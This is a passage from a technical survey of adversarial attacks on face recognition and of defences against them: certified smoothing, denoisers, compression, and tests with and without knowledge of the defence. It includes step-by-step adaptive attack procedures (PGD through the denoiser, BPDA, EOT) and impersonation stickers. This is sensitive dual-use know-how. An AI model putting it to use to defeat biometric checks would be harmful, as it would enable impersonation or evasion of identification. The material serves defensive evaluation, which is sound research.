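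For an impostor pair, the radius is instead the distance within which the average score cannot rise above the threshold. When the average score is 0, the radius is only 0.063. The software can also compute a radius for the photograph it receives, without knowing whether someone has altered it. If that photograph matches with a radius of 0.147, every photograph within 0.147 of it would also match, so a perturbation smaller than 0.147 cannot have caused the match.

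Raising σ widens the radius only if the average score does not fall too far. Even with an average score of 0.999, covering a length of 6.1 would take noise of σ = 2, twice the full range of pixel values. The noise in the example is already 64 steps per value, which is why denoising comes before recognition. A better denoiser brings the embeddings of the noisy copies closer to the clean one, which raises the average score of a genuine pair.

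Gaussian noise of equal strength in every pixel certifies only a ball in the L2 norm, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out. Other noise distributions certify other shapes. The overview also cites several negative results that suggest an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

### The number of noisy copies

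The software can only estimate the average, so a certificate has to allow for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on that error, gives the following for a measured average of 0.6 at 99.9% confidence:

| Noisy copies | True average is at least | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.009 |
| 8 | No useful limit | None |

Denoising ten thousand copies one after another would take 33 minutes with DBLP, a fast diffusion purifier that needs 0.2 seconds per image. A small autoencoder is a more realistic choice.

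The number of copies does not grow with the gallery, because the average of the scores equals the dot product of the averaged embedding and f(r). The software can therefore average the embeddings once and compare the result with every reference. It should not rescale the averaged embedding to length one. Rescaling can only raise a positive score, which is harmless for genuine pairs but can push an impostor pair over the threshold despite its certificate.

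### Feature-Space Smoothing

Recent work certifies the embedding itself. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives an L2 certificate for averaged embeddings in a task that resembles open-set face recognition, where the network must sort images into new classes after seeing a few examples of each. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) put a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged embedding of an attacked image and the embedding of the clean one, and train a denoiser to raise that bound.

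The denoiser is a U-Net with about 10 million parameters. Its loss is

L = 1 − E[ cos( f(D(x + n)), f(x) ) ] + λ · E‖D(x + n) − x‖

The first part of the loss is a cosine loss on the embedding, as suggested earlier for face denoisers, but computed on Gaussian noise instead of attacks. Gaussian noise is the right choice for a certificate because the certified radius depends only on how the system performs under that noise. The second part of the loss is a pixel term. A second small network, the mapper, corrects the embedding produced by the encoder, whose weights stay fixed.

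Xia and colleagues tested this on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, networks that turn pictures into vectors comparable with those of captions. They trained on 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and tested on 2,500 others from the same classes. An image counts as certified if its cosine is guaranteed to stay above 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.5, the results were:

| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius, with denoiser and mapper | Certified at length 0.25 | Certified at length 0.5 |
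|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 94.3% | 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 98.1% | 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 74.0% | 22.0% |

The last two columns are for the version with the denoiser and mapper. These radii may be slightly too large, because Xia and colleagues compute them from the estimated average, whereas they use a lower confidence bound for the ordinary classifier smoothing they compare against.

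The denoiser accounts for most of the improvement. In a classification test with CLIP, the average radius was 0.34 for smoothing alone, 0.62 with the mapper, 0.73 with the denoiser and 0.82 with both. The test does not measure the effects of the two parts of the denoiser's loss separately.

Attacks suggest that the certificates understate the defence's robustness. Xia and colleagues ran APGD with full access to the denoiser, mapper and encoder. With perturbations of length 1, where the certificates guarantee nothing for CLIP, the attack did not bring the cosine below 0.5 on any image. At length 4, 58.2% of images withstood the attack, and at length 8 only 5.4% did.

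A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 would not be enough for face verification, because it allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees. A genuine pair with a score of 0.6 is 53 degrees apart, and a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to 78 degrees, so the embedding can turn by only 25 degrees before the match could fail. Staying within that limit requires a cosine of at least 0.90. It is better to certify face verification by bounding the score against the reference directly, as in the formula for R, because the embedding may also turn in directions that do not affect that score.

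Xia and colleagues' results on two prediction tasks suggest what to expect in identification. On classification with the 50 ImageNet classes, CLIP with σ = 0.5 gave correct and certified answers for 72.6% of images at length 0.5. On the other task, finding the right caption for a photograph among many similar ones, the share was 3.6%. They attribute the difference to captions whose embeddings lie close together, so that a small shift in the image's embedding can change the answer. A large face gallery, with many people who look alike, is probably more like the caption task.

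Too much noise also worsened results on the caption task. The average radius rose from 0.068 at σ = 0.125 to 0.100 at σ = 0.25, then fell to 0.035 at σ = 0.5. At the highest noise level, only 26.8% of photographs had a correct and certified caption even at length zero, while CLIP without smoothing found the right caption for 56.1%.

### Certificates computed on face embedders

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, certified ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet against visible changes to the face rather than faint changes to the pixels. They produced faces with StyleGAN, a face generator, and added the noise to its latent code along five directions controlling pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. For each direction, they judged by eye how far the face could change and still look like the same person.

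Within those limits, ArcFace was still correct on 84.9% of 5,000 generated faces under PGD. The certificates, computed for 500 faces with 10,000 draws each, covered a share that Pérez and colleagues call "remarkably low". They conclude that stronger attacks can fool these embedders, which may be true but does not follow from the certificates, since these only show how much the method can guarantee. The embedders were not trained on such noise and had no denoiser to remove it, and either gap could have kept the radii small.

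Random testing is more informative for changes of this kind than for pixel changes, because with five directions, the worst one moves the score only √5, or about 2.2, times as far as a typical one.

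## Testing against attacks made without knowledge of the denoiser

In this test, the attacker computes a perturbation against the embedder alone, and the tester then puts a denoiser in front of the embedder. The attacked photograph is already final, so the attacker cannot adapt it to the denoiser.

Real attackers can lack knowledge of the denoiser. Someone may have submitted a perturbed passport photograph years before the passport office installed a denoiser, which can then clean every photograph on file. Others may not know that the system has one, since the operator has no reason to advertise it. An attacker without access to the embedder may compute the perturbation on a public one and hope that it transfers. People who perturb their own photographs before posting them, to prevent face recognition systems from identifying them, also have to choose an image before they know what will process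 it.

This test gives an upper limit on a denoiser's robustness, because attackers who know about the denoiser can use the same adversarial images. A denoiser that fails the test is therefore also vulnerable to those attackers.

### Running the test

1. Set the threshold on clean pairs, and choose test pairs of people who do not appear in the denoiser's training set.
2. Attack one photograph in each pair through the bare embedder, using dodging for genuine pairs and impersonation for impostor pairs. Include at least one attack that the denoiser did not see in training.
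3. Save the attacked photographs as ordinary image files. Files store whole steps from 0 to 255, so changes of less than half a step disappear.
4. Score the files without the denoiser to confirm that the attack still works.
5. Score the same files, and the clean photographs, with the denoiser.
6. Score them once more through a control that does everything the defence does except denoise, such as cropping, resizing or converting to grey.
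7. Report genuine and impostor pairs separately for each attack and budget.

Defences that retrain the embedder need a different control. An embedder retrained with feature-denoising blocks has new weights, so an attack made on the original embedder has to transfer to the new one. Transferred attacks often fail even when there is no defence, as they did in Tong and colleagues' tests. The control should therefore be a second embedder trained in the same way without the blocks.

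### Two comparisons on LFW

Ren and colleagues compared perturbation inactivation with seven other defences for ArcFace, four of which have not appeared earlier in this report. Quilting replaces small patches of the photograph with similar patches from clean photographs. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the photograph from a random sample of its pixels and favours smooth results. PixelDefend changes the photograph to make it more probable under a generative model. MTER trains the embedder on attacked faces. The table gives equal error rates at the study's usual perturbation budget. Every column except the last uses LFW.

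| Defence | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD | PGD, MegaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% | 99.09% |
| PixelDefend | 2.05% | 18.02% | 70.26% | 97.58% | 94.20% |
| Total variation minimisation | 2.95% | 19.94% | 73.21% | 96.62% | 95.12% |
| MTER | 2.62% | 10.03% | 24.89% | 61.06% | 66.95% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 2.18% | 12.56% | 25.95% | 54.07% | – |
| HGD | 1.08% | 17.35% | 20.48% | 49.69% | 52.27% |
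| MagNet | 1.52% | 7.84% | 14.56% | 46.07% | 47.07% |
| Quilting | 8.77% | 9.04% | 25.10% | 45.79% | 47.13% |
| Feature denoising | 0.94% | 20.29% | 28.96% | 31.27% | 49.09% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 1.95% | 6.15% | 7.86% | 29.77% | 33.37% |

HGD and MagNet stop PGD from controlling the decision, but their error rates are near 50%, so the resulting scores are hardly better than guesses. Perturbation inactivation does better, but almost 30% of attacked pairs are still misclassified, compared with 2% of clean pairs. PixelDefend and total variation minimisation cut the FGSM error by more than half but do almost nothing against PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made them look useful.

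Perturbation inactivation beats feature denoising by only 1.5 points under PGD on LFW. With 3,000 pairs of each kind, sampling error alone is between half a point and a point for each figure. On MegaFace the difference is 16 points, because feature denoising did much worse there. The purifier also worked in front of a second embedder, LightCNN, reducing the PGD error from 99.73% to 29.98%.

Zhou and colleagues compared their own purifier, A-VAE, with a different set of defences. They used a ResNet-50 embedder and set the threshold to give a false match rate of 1%. Two of these defences compress the image. ComDefend uses a learned compressor, and feature distillation uses a version of JPEG adapted to neural networks. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of same-identity pairs that the system accepted, and the second is the percentage of different-identity pairs that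 it rejected.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM, 8 steps | PGD, 8 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 / 99.2 | 19.0 / 30.0 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 1.7 |
| Adversarial training | 98.1 / 99.3 | 17.7 / 73.7 | 2.3 / 19.0 | 0.0 / 41.7 |
| Feature denoising | 95.0 / 95.3 | 21.3 / 73.0 | 7.3 / 26.0 | 2.0 / 57.0 |
| Total variation minimisation | 99.0 / 99.1 | 34.3 / 35.7 | 30.7 / 35.3 | 0.7 / 2.0 |
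| Quilting | 98.0 / 99.3 | 59.3 / 68.0 | 66.7 / 78.3 | 23.0 / 3.7 |
| ComDefend | 98.9 / 99.0 | 28.1 / 38.9 | 2.2 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 1.7 |
| Feature distillation | 99.0 / 99.3 | 38.3 / 38.0 | 14.3 / 19.0 | 0.3 / 2.7 |
| HGD | 94.3 / 100.0 | 38.7 / 79.0 | 15.0 / 64.7 | 4.0 / 59.7 |
| A-VAE | 92.7 / 100.0 | 63.7 / 86.3 | 69.7 / 96.0 | 42.3 / 79.7 |

A-VAE did best under every attack, although several defences protected one kind of pair far better than the other. Zhou and colleagues used images attacked with FGSM at 8 steps to train the adversarial training, feature denoising and HGD defences, so the FGSM column does not test these three against an unfamiliar attack.

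PGD is the stronger attack on the bare embedder, but A-VAE and quilting did better on PGD images than on FGSM images. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 8 steps, while PGD probably changes many values by less and so leaves the purifier less to remove. HGD did better on FGSM images, as we would expect from its training. An attack's strength against the bare embedder therefore doesn't reliably predict its strength against an embedder protected by a denoiser.

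Zhou and colleagues also tried the attack on the generator's code instead of the pixels, and ignored the rest of the purification. Without a defence, the embedder accepted 8.0% of same-identity pairs and rejected 45.1% of different-identity pairs. A-VAE raised these figures to 64.4% and 68.7%.

The two comparisons cannot be merged into one ranking. They use different embedders and training data, and one limits the total size of the perturbation while the other limits the change to each pixel value. Their metrics also differ, since the threshold used to compute an EER can change after the attack, whereas the accuracy is measured at a fixed threshold.

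Zhou and colleagues' figures limit what their equal error rates would have been. After PGD, their embedder with feature denoising wrongly rejected 92.7% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepted 74.0% of impostor pairs. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so the equal error rate must lie between 74.0% and 92.7%. Ren and colleagues measured 31.27% for the same defence. For total variation minimisation, the limits are 64.7% and 69.3%, and Ren and colleagues measured 96.62%. Feature denoising did much better in Ren and colleagues' study, and total variation minimisation did much better in Zhou and colleagues', so a difference in attack strength cannot fully explain the differences between their results. A developer choosing between defences has to test them on the same embedder with the same attacks.

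### Commercial services and stickers

TALFW is a copy of LFW whose photographs carry perturbations from DFANet, an attack designed to transfer between face embedders. Ren and colleagues sent these photographs to four commercial services, first as they were and then after perturbation inactivation. They did not retrain the purifier, and the services' operators did not need to change anything. The table shows the true match rate (the share of genuine pairs accepted) at two false match rates.

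| Recogniser | At 1%, attacked | At 1%, purified | At 0.1%, attacked | At 0.1%, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10.17% | 85.83% | 2.9% | 69.02% |
| Microsoft | 12.97% | 65.44% | 5.4% | 40.28% |
| Baidu | 11.2% | 64.88% | 2.5% | 40.96% |
| Face++ | 11.57% | 63.81% | 3.13% | 43.72% |
| ArcFace | 3.4% | 57.4% | 0.53% | 28.47% |

This is good evidence that a purifier can weaken an attack on a recogniser that neither the attacker nor the developer has seen. An ArcFace model trained on attacked images reached only 5.23% at a false match rate of 1%. But even with the purifier, three of the services rejected about a third of genuine pairs.

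Ren and colleagues do not report the services' results on clean photographs, so we cannot tell how many of these rejections come from the attack and how many from the purifier. We can make a rough estimate for ArcFace. Purification lowered its EER on TALFW from 42.53% to 12.1%, and its EER on purified clean LFW pairs is 1.95%, so most of the remaining error on TALFW comes from perturbations that the purifier did not remove.

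They also tested a sticker. The attacker computes one pattern of 20 by 72 pixels that, when placed on anybody's forehead, makes that person match a chosen victim. The sticker covers about 11% of the crop, and its pixels may take any value. Ren and colleagues pasted it digitally onto photographs of 1,000 people and used a threshold of 0.2. Without a defence, 74.4% of these people matched the victim. With one, the share was:

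| Defence | Matched the victim |
|---|---|
| Perturbation inactivation | 2.4% |
| MagNet | 4.1% |
| MTER | 6.6% |
| PixelDefend | 7.3% |
| Quilting | 7.8% |
| Feature denoising | 9.3% |
| HGD | 10.9% |
| Total variation minimisation | 14.0% |

Total variation minimisation did worst because the attacker had already made the sticker smooth by including total variation in the objective used to compute it. The low figures should be interpreted with some caution because every pair in the test is an impostor pair, so a denoiser that made all faces unrecognisable would score 0%.

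### Blur against restoration in the 2025 challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held with the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). Teams in its resilience track submitted complete recognition systems. The organisers computed their gradient-based attacks on an ArcFace model that was not part of any entry, so these attacks had to transfer to the submitted systems. The hidden test set had 44,000 dodging images and 220,000 impersonation images.

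Team-Roma won by blurring each photograph with a Gaussian filter before passing it to FaceNet. The runner-up, Gradient Ascent, used a large transformer network built to restore damaged images, followed by the IR-SE50 embedder. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are variants of FGSM designed to transfer well. The grid attack draws black lines across the face, and the bit attack alters the most significant bits of the pixel values. Each cell gives the EER, followed by the attack's success rate.

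| Attack | Blur and FaceNet | Restoration and IR-SE50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11% / – | 12.90% / – |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 6.46% / 14.00% | 15.03% / 20.81% |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 11.68% / 40.63% | 16.65% / 27.57% |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 4.48% / 6.10% | 12.45% / 10.86% |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 7.09% / 19.84% | 13.04% / 13.87% |
| Grid, dodging | 24.17% / 71.09% | 30.09% / 73.15% |
| Bits, dodging | 22.89% / 81.75% | 50.65% / 99.95% |

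Tremoço and colleagues suggest that the restoration network may not have fully removed the perturbations. A simpler explanation seems to be that Team-Roma had the better embedder, since its EER was almost nine points lower before any attack. All four FGSM variants raised the restoration system's EER by less than the blur system's. PI-FGSM dodging, for example, added 3.8 points to the restoration system's EER and 7.6 to the blur system's.

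The competition did not test either embedder without its denoiser. FaceNet may have resisted much of the attack without one, because the perturbations were generated using ArcFace, so the result is no reason to prefer blur to restoration. A clearer warning is that neither denoiser was effective against the grid and bit attacks, which use no gradients.

### Compression as a denoiser

Many systems compress photographs to save space, and compression discards fine detail, where many perturbations lie. Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, tested whether compression also removes attacks. They compressed face crops to 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough to fit in a barcode on an identity document.

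The attacker in these tests cannot see the embedder, send it queries or use its training data. The first attack uses no network. It suppresses the photograph's high frequencies and adds crafted high-frequency noise. The second uses a small autoencoder that the attacker trains on other people's faces, and the third uses CLIP as a substitute for the embedder. At a budget of 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 15 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attacked and clean photographs, averaged over four embedders, fell to 0.63 with either of the first two attacks and to 0.76 with CLIP.

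Hurtik and Sochor measure how much of an attack survives compression by compressing both the clean and the attacked version of a photograph and computing the cosine similarity of each to the original. The difference between the two similarities is the remaining effect of the attack. The table shows this difference for the high-frequency attack at 1,024 bytes, next to ArcFace's EER on compressed photographs without an attack.

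| Compression | Clean EER | Cosine gap left by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.37 |
| Hurtik and Sochor's learned codec | 0.14% | 0.33 |
| WebP | 0.09% | 0.31 |
| JPEG | 0.25% | 0.26 |
| JPEG 2000 | 3.23% | 0.07 |

JPEG 2000 removes about four fifths of the attack, but its clean error rate is far higher than that of the other codecs. The learned codec, which Hurtik and Sochor trained to preserve identity, removes only about a tenth. Compressing to a smaller file removes more of the attack but raises the clean error rate further. At 512 bytes, JPEG reduces the gap to 0.06, but ArcFace's clean EER rises to 33.4%.

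The gap can also shrink because the compressed photograph no longer resembles the original person, whether or not it was attacked. Hurtik and Sochor point out that the figures must be read alongside the clean results, and they do not report how many attacks would succeed at a fixed threshold. Still, their results give little reason to rely on ordinary compression as a defence, since the codecs that keep faces recognisable also keep most of the perturbation.

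### Protective perturbations

Technically, the same test applies when people add a dodging perturbation to their own photographs before posting them. Here the person posting the photograph is the attacker, and the company collecting it is the defender. The company can install a denoiser at any later time, but the perturbation in the posted copy cannot be changed in response.

The same-identity figures in Zhou and colleagues' table can be read as showing that PGD at 8 steps protected every photograph against the bare embedder, but that the system recognised 69.7% of them after A-VAE was applied. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, it recognised 42.3% after A-VAE. Someone relying on either attack would have lost much of the protection without noticing.

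Even without a denoiser, an attack can fail when the recognition system uses a different face detector from the attacker's. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same ArcFace model for attack and recognition and changed only the software that finds and crops the face. They perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities with MIM (iterated FGSM with momentum) and with LowKey and TIP-IM, two methods designed to protect privacy. When the system used the same detector as the attack, at least 99% of perturbed photographs escaped recognition. With a different detector, the share fell as low as 22% for LowKey, 31% for MIM and 51% for TIP-IM, which was allowed larger perturbations. Changing how the image was shrunk made little difference.

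LowKey's objective includes a blurred copy of the photograph, so its perturbation is meant to survive Gaussian blur, but this did not protect it against a different crop. Croft and colleagues then computed each perturbation over crops from five randomly chosen detectors and over several ways of resizing. When the system used the OpenCV detector and the original attack had used the MTCNN detector, LowKey's success rose from 66% to 90% and MIM's from 69% to 89%.

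Most recognition systems align faces, but Croft and colleagues did not. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that alignment largely cancels the difference between detectors. Alignment can also undo a perturbation. They examined thirteen published protection methods and found that most of the tests shrank the whole photograph to the embedder's input size, or cropped it to the detector's box, without aligning the face.

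Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same 1,000 protected photographs both ways. They attacked three embedders and tested on a fourth, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. The table gives the share of photographs that escaped recognition. MI-FGSM is another name for iterated FGSM with momentum. The budget-allocating attack, from the same team, sets how far each pixel may change.

| Protection | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
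|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, computed through alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% |
| Budget-allocating attack | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Budget-allocating attack, computed through alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% |

To find the cause, they added the alignment steps one at a time. Cropping weakened MI-FGSM by 4.7 points, rotation by 1.5, and resampling the face at a different size by 26.6. In a separate test on one embedder, shifting the sampling positions by half an output pixel weakened the attack by 55.5 points. MI-FGSM's perturbation consists mostly of high frequencies, which work only if the software samples the photograph at the expected positions.

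The remedy is to include the alignment step when computing the perturbation. The gradient is propagated from the score back through the crop to the original photograph, and small random shifts in the estimated eye, nose and mouth positions simulate the use of different detectors. LowKey did something similar in 2021, but most later methods leave it out.

A perturbation can also survive if it varies smoothly across the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues computed MI-FGSM's perturbation at 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it, which removes most of its high frequencies. A half-pixel shift then reduced protection by 0.4 points instead of 31.2. On aligned crops, the smooth version protected 31.5% of photographs, compared with 38.4% for the original. Concentrating the changes on the face raised the smooth version's protection to 87.6%, but also doubled the maximum change allowed to any pixel.

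Neither Croft and colleagues nor Parlayıcı and colleagues placed a trained denoiser in front of the embedder, but their results suggest that smooth perturbations would survive one. A filter that averages neighbouring pixels removes little of a smooth perturbation, and a purifier would have to redraw coarse parts of the face, which carry identity, to remove it. Someone who knows which denoiser to expect could include it when computing the perturbation, as Parlayıcı and colleagues include alignment, but the attack would then be adaptive.

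The company still has two advantages. First, it usually has several photographs of each person and needs only one to match. If each of five photographs independently has an 86% chance of escaping, there is only a 47% chance that all five escape. If each has a 98.2% chance, the chance that all five escape is 91%. Second, the company can run the same photograph through several denoisers and accept any match, although each extra attempt also increases the chance of matching a stranger.

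## Testing against an attacker who knows the denoiser

An adaptive attacker treats the denoiser and the embedder as one longer network and computes the perturbation against both. This takes little extra skill. Most denoisers are neural networks too, so the software that works backwards through the embedder to find each pixel's effect on the score can usually continue through the denoiser.

### What the attacker gains

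With a denoiser D in place, the system computes the score s(D(x + δ), r). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the perturbation is

∇_δ s(D(x + δ), r) = Jᵀ g

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the denoised image, and J contains the derivative of every output pixel of D with respect to every input pixel. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence leaves out J and uses much of the budget on changes that the denoiser removes. Multiplying g by Jᵀ shifts the budget to changes that survive denoising.

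Projection onto k eigenvectors, the simplest purifier, shows how much an attacker gains by knowing the denoiser. In this case, J is the projection matrix BBᵀ. Suppose the score is linear and its gradient is spread evenly over all d = 12,544 directions of a grey crop. The projection shortens an unaware perturbation to √(k/d) of its length, and what remains lines up only partly with the gradient, so the perturbation keeps k/d of its effect on the score. An adaptive attacker keeps √(k/d) of the effect by choosing a perturbation entirely within the span of the eigenvectors.

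| Eigenvectors kept | Effect kept, unaware | Effect kept, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16% | 40% |
| 200 | 1.6% | 13% |

Ren and colleagues tested the projection with 200 eigenvectors on LFW. The equal error rate was 22.93% when the attacker used PGD without knowing about the projection, and rose to 93.18% when the attacker adapted PGD to it.

### Running the attack

1. Join the denoiser and the embedder in one program and run PGD on the final score. Check that the gradient passes through both.
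2. Where a step of the denoiser has no useful gradient, substitute an approximation on the backward pass.
3. If the denoiser is random, average the gradient over several draws.
4. Start from several random points, and keep doubling the number of iterations until the success rate stops rising.
5. Repeat the attack with smaller and larger budgets.
6. Add the images from the defence-unaware test, and count a pair as broken if any attack breaks it.
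7. Report dodging and impersonation of a chosen victim separately, at the threshold set on clean pairs.

A denoiser that rounds pixel values to multiples of 16 shows why the second step is needed. Its output stays the same under tiny changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Larger changes still get through. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced a remedy in 2018, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real denoiser forwards, but on the way back replaces its derivative with that of a smoother function. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, use the simplest replacement, which treats the denoiser as if it returned its input unchanged:

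∇ₓ s(D(x), r) ≈ ∇_z s(z, r), evaluated at z = D(x)

Replacing the denoiser's derivative with the identity works well when the denoiser changes the photograph only a little, but it can be a poor choice for a strong purifier. In the projection example it drops the factor BBᵀ, so the attacker is back to 1.6% of the effect instead of 13%. A tester should use the denoiser's own derivative wherever it has one.

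The third step is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker aims at the average score over the denoiser's random draws and estimates its gradient from k of them:

∇ ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ s(Dᵢ(x), r)

where Dᵢ is the denoiser with its i-th draw. Averaging 20 draws reduces the random error in the gradient by a factor of about 4.5 and takes 20 times as much computation. An attacker who knew in advance which random numbers the system would use could skip the averaging and attack that one fixed version of the denoiser.

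### Adaptive attacks on ArcFace

Ren and colleagues attacked five defences for ArcFace this way. In separate tests, they also attacked their autoencoder and the fixed projections. The table gives equal error rates on LFW, except in the last column. MTER is the defence that trains the embedder on attacked faces.

| Defence | PGD, unaware | FGSM, adaptive | DeepFool, adaptive | PGD, adaptive | PGD, adaptive, MegaFace |
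|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.71% | 41.97% | 89.49% | 99.71% | 99.10% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 54.07% | 75.69% | 95.23% | 99.09% | – |
| MagNet | 46.07% | 41.64% | 51.88% | 98.74% | 99.09% |
| MTER | 61.06% | 69.21% | 73.59% | 98.08% | 97.91% |
| HGD | 49.69% | 36.67% | 80.75% | 89.64% | 96.18% |
| Feature denoising | 31.27% | 37.99% | 82.27% | 87.66% | 94.33% |
| Perturbation inactivation | 29.77% | 14.51% | 34.66% | 63.32% | 61.12% |

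Under adaptive PGD, the autoencoder, MagNet and MTER are almost as easy to fool as bare ArcFace. Feature denoising nearly matched perturbation inactivation in the unaware test on LFW, but its error rate almost triples in the adaptive test. In earlier tests on simpler images, attackers who knew about HGD or MagNet's autoencoder also defeated them almost every time. Ren and colleagues left quilting, total variation minimisation and PixelDefend out of the adaptive test because they take too much computation, so the unaware results for these three defences are only upper limits on their robustness.

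Under FGSM, ArcFace has a much higher error rate with the autoencoder (75.69%) than without it (41.97%). MagNet, MTER, HGD and feature denoising also do worse than no defence on MegaFace, with error rates between 60% and 76% against 50.87%. This may be partly because FGSM's single long step is a poor attack on bare ArcFace, where PGD reaches 99.71% with the same budget. If a denoiser makes the score change more evenly along that step, FGSM works better. The attacked input may also cause the autoencoder itself to make errors. Ren and colleagues do not test either explanation.

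Perturbation inactivation performs best, but its EER rose from 63.32% to 88.37% when Ren and colleagues ran PGD for 100 iterations. That is about the same as HGD and feature denoising in the standard run. They did not test the other defences against the longer attack, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain. Perturbation inactivation also depends on suitable eigenvectors in this setting. With eigenvectors from LFW, its EER on MegaFace under adaptive PGD was 83.57%.

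It kept a much clearer lead against the forehead sticker, which made 74.4% of people match the victim when there was no defence. The table shows the share of people who matched when the attacker computed the sticker without and with knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | Sticker, unaware | Sticker, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inactivation | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| MagNet | 4.1% | 34.9% |
| HGD | 10.9% | 45.7% |
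| MTER | 6.6% | 48.5% |
| Feature denoising | 9.3% | 54.2% |

A plausible reason is that each eigenvector covers the whole face. A small sticker with sharp edges is hard to reproduce from a limited number of eigenvectors, so the projection distorts it even when the attacker has planned for the projection.

Ren and colleagues also ran the evolutionary attack, which needs no gradient. It starts from an image that already fools the system and shrinks the change step by step, using only the system's decisions. After 10,000 steps on LFW, the mean squared change needed for dodging was 0.00009 for undefended ArcFace, 0.0039 for HGD and 0.031 for perturbation inactivation. For impersonation, the figures were 0.00006, 0.0005 and 0.029.

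These numbers make perturbation inactivation look far safer than the PGD results do. If pixel values lie between −1 and 1, the PGD budget of 0.04 allows a mean squared change of at most 0.0016, so the evolutionary attack still needed a perturbation more than four times as long as one that often works for PGD. An attacker limited to queries faces a harder task, but a tester with access to the gradient should not use a query-only attack to measure the defence's robustness.

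### Signs of a failed attack

A low success rate can mean that few harmful perturbations exist or that the attack did not find them. If the attack fails because the defence makes its gradients useless, the apparent robustness is gradient masking. It disappears once someone approximates the gradient or finds a way around it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one. The iterated attack can correct its direction as it goes, so with useful gradients it should do at least as well.
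- An attack without access to the defence succeeds more often than one with full access.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images, although it could replace the photograph with any other.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.

Badly chosen attack settings, such as too few iterations, can produce some of the same signs even when the defence's gradients are good. In both cases the reported robustness is too high.

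Two of the signs appear in the results of Zhou and colleagues, who tested five defences with a budget of 8 steps. They attacked their own purifier, A-VAE, with BPDA, and they attacked ComDefend, a learned compressor that adds random noise, with EOT. The table gives each defence's accuracy, averaged over genuine and impostor pairs.

| Defence | PGD, unaware | PGD, adaptive | FGSM, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
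| Adversarial training | 10.7% | 0.5% | 39.3% |
| Feature denoising | 16.7% | 1.0% | 31.0% |
| ComDefend | 8.5% | 23.2% | 40.8% |
| HGD | 39.8% | 51.8% | 36.5% |
| A-VAE | 82.8% | 57.3% | 55.2% |

HGD appears to resist PGD better when the attacker knows about the denoiser, with an accuracy of 51.8% compared with 39.8% when the attacker does not. The higher figure overstates HGD's robustness, because an attacker who knows about the denoiser could still submit the images generated without that knowledge. ComDefend's accuracy is also higher against the attacker who knows about it. For HGD and A-VAE, one step of FGSM also lowers accuracy more than adaptive PGD with the same perturbation budget.

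Zhou and colleagues do not comment on these reversals. Their adaptive PGD attack was most likely too weak. HGD is an ordinary U-net with a usable gradient, and Ren and colleagues' adaptive PGD attack brought its EER to 89.64%, although they used a different embedder and norm.

The lowest figure in each row gives a better estimate. Accuracy under the best available attack is at most 8.5% for ComDefend, 36.5% for HGD and 55.2% for A-VAE. Counting a pair as broken when any attack breaks it could lower these limits but not raise them. A-VAE still leads by a wide margin, but its lead depends on the attack that gives odd results in two other rows. Zhou and colleagues conclude more cautiously that A-VAE does not rely entirely on gradient masking.

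The averages also obscure a difference between the two kinds of attack. Under adaptive FGSM with the same budget, HGD accepted only 10.3% of genuine pairs but rejected 62.7% of impostor pairs. An operator worried about break-ins would judge HGD very differently from one searching a watch list.

### Five checks on perturbation inactivation

Perturbation inactivation selects eigenvectors by random draws, so it could owe its results to gradient masking. Ren and colleagues argue that it does not. They obtain a gradient for the draws by reparameterisation, a standard method that separates the random part of a draw from the part the network controls. They add that the trained network's draws vary too little to confuse an attacker. They also checked for all five warning signs, with attacks that knew the defence unless the list says otherwise:

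- Iterated FGSM reached an EER of 26.73%, compared with 14.51% for one step.
- DI²-FGSM, an attack designed to transfer between networks, reached 6.81% when computed against bare ArcFace. This is less than the 14.51% of adaptive FGSM.
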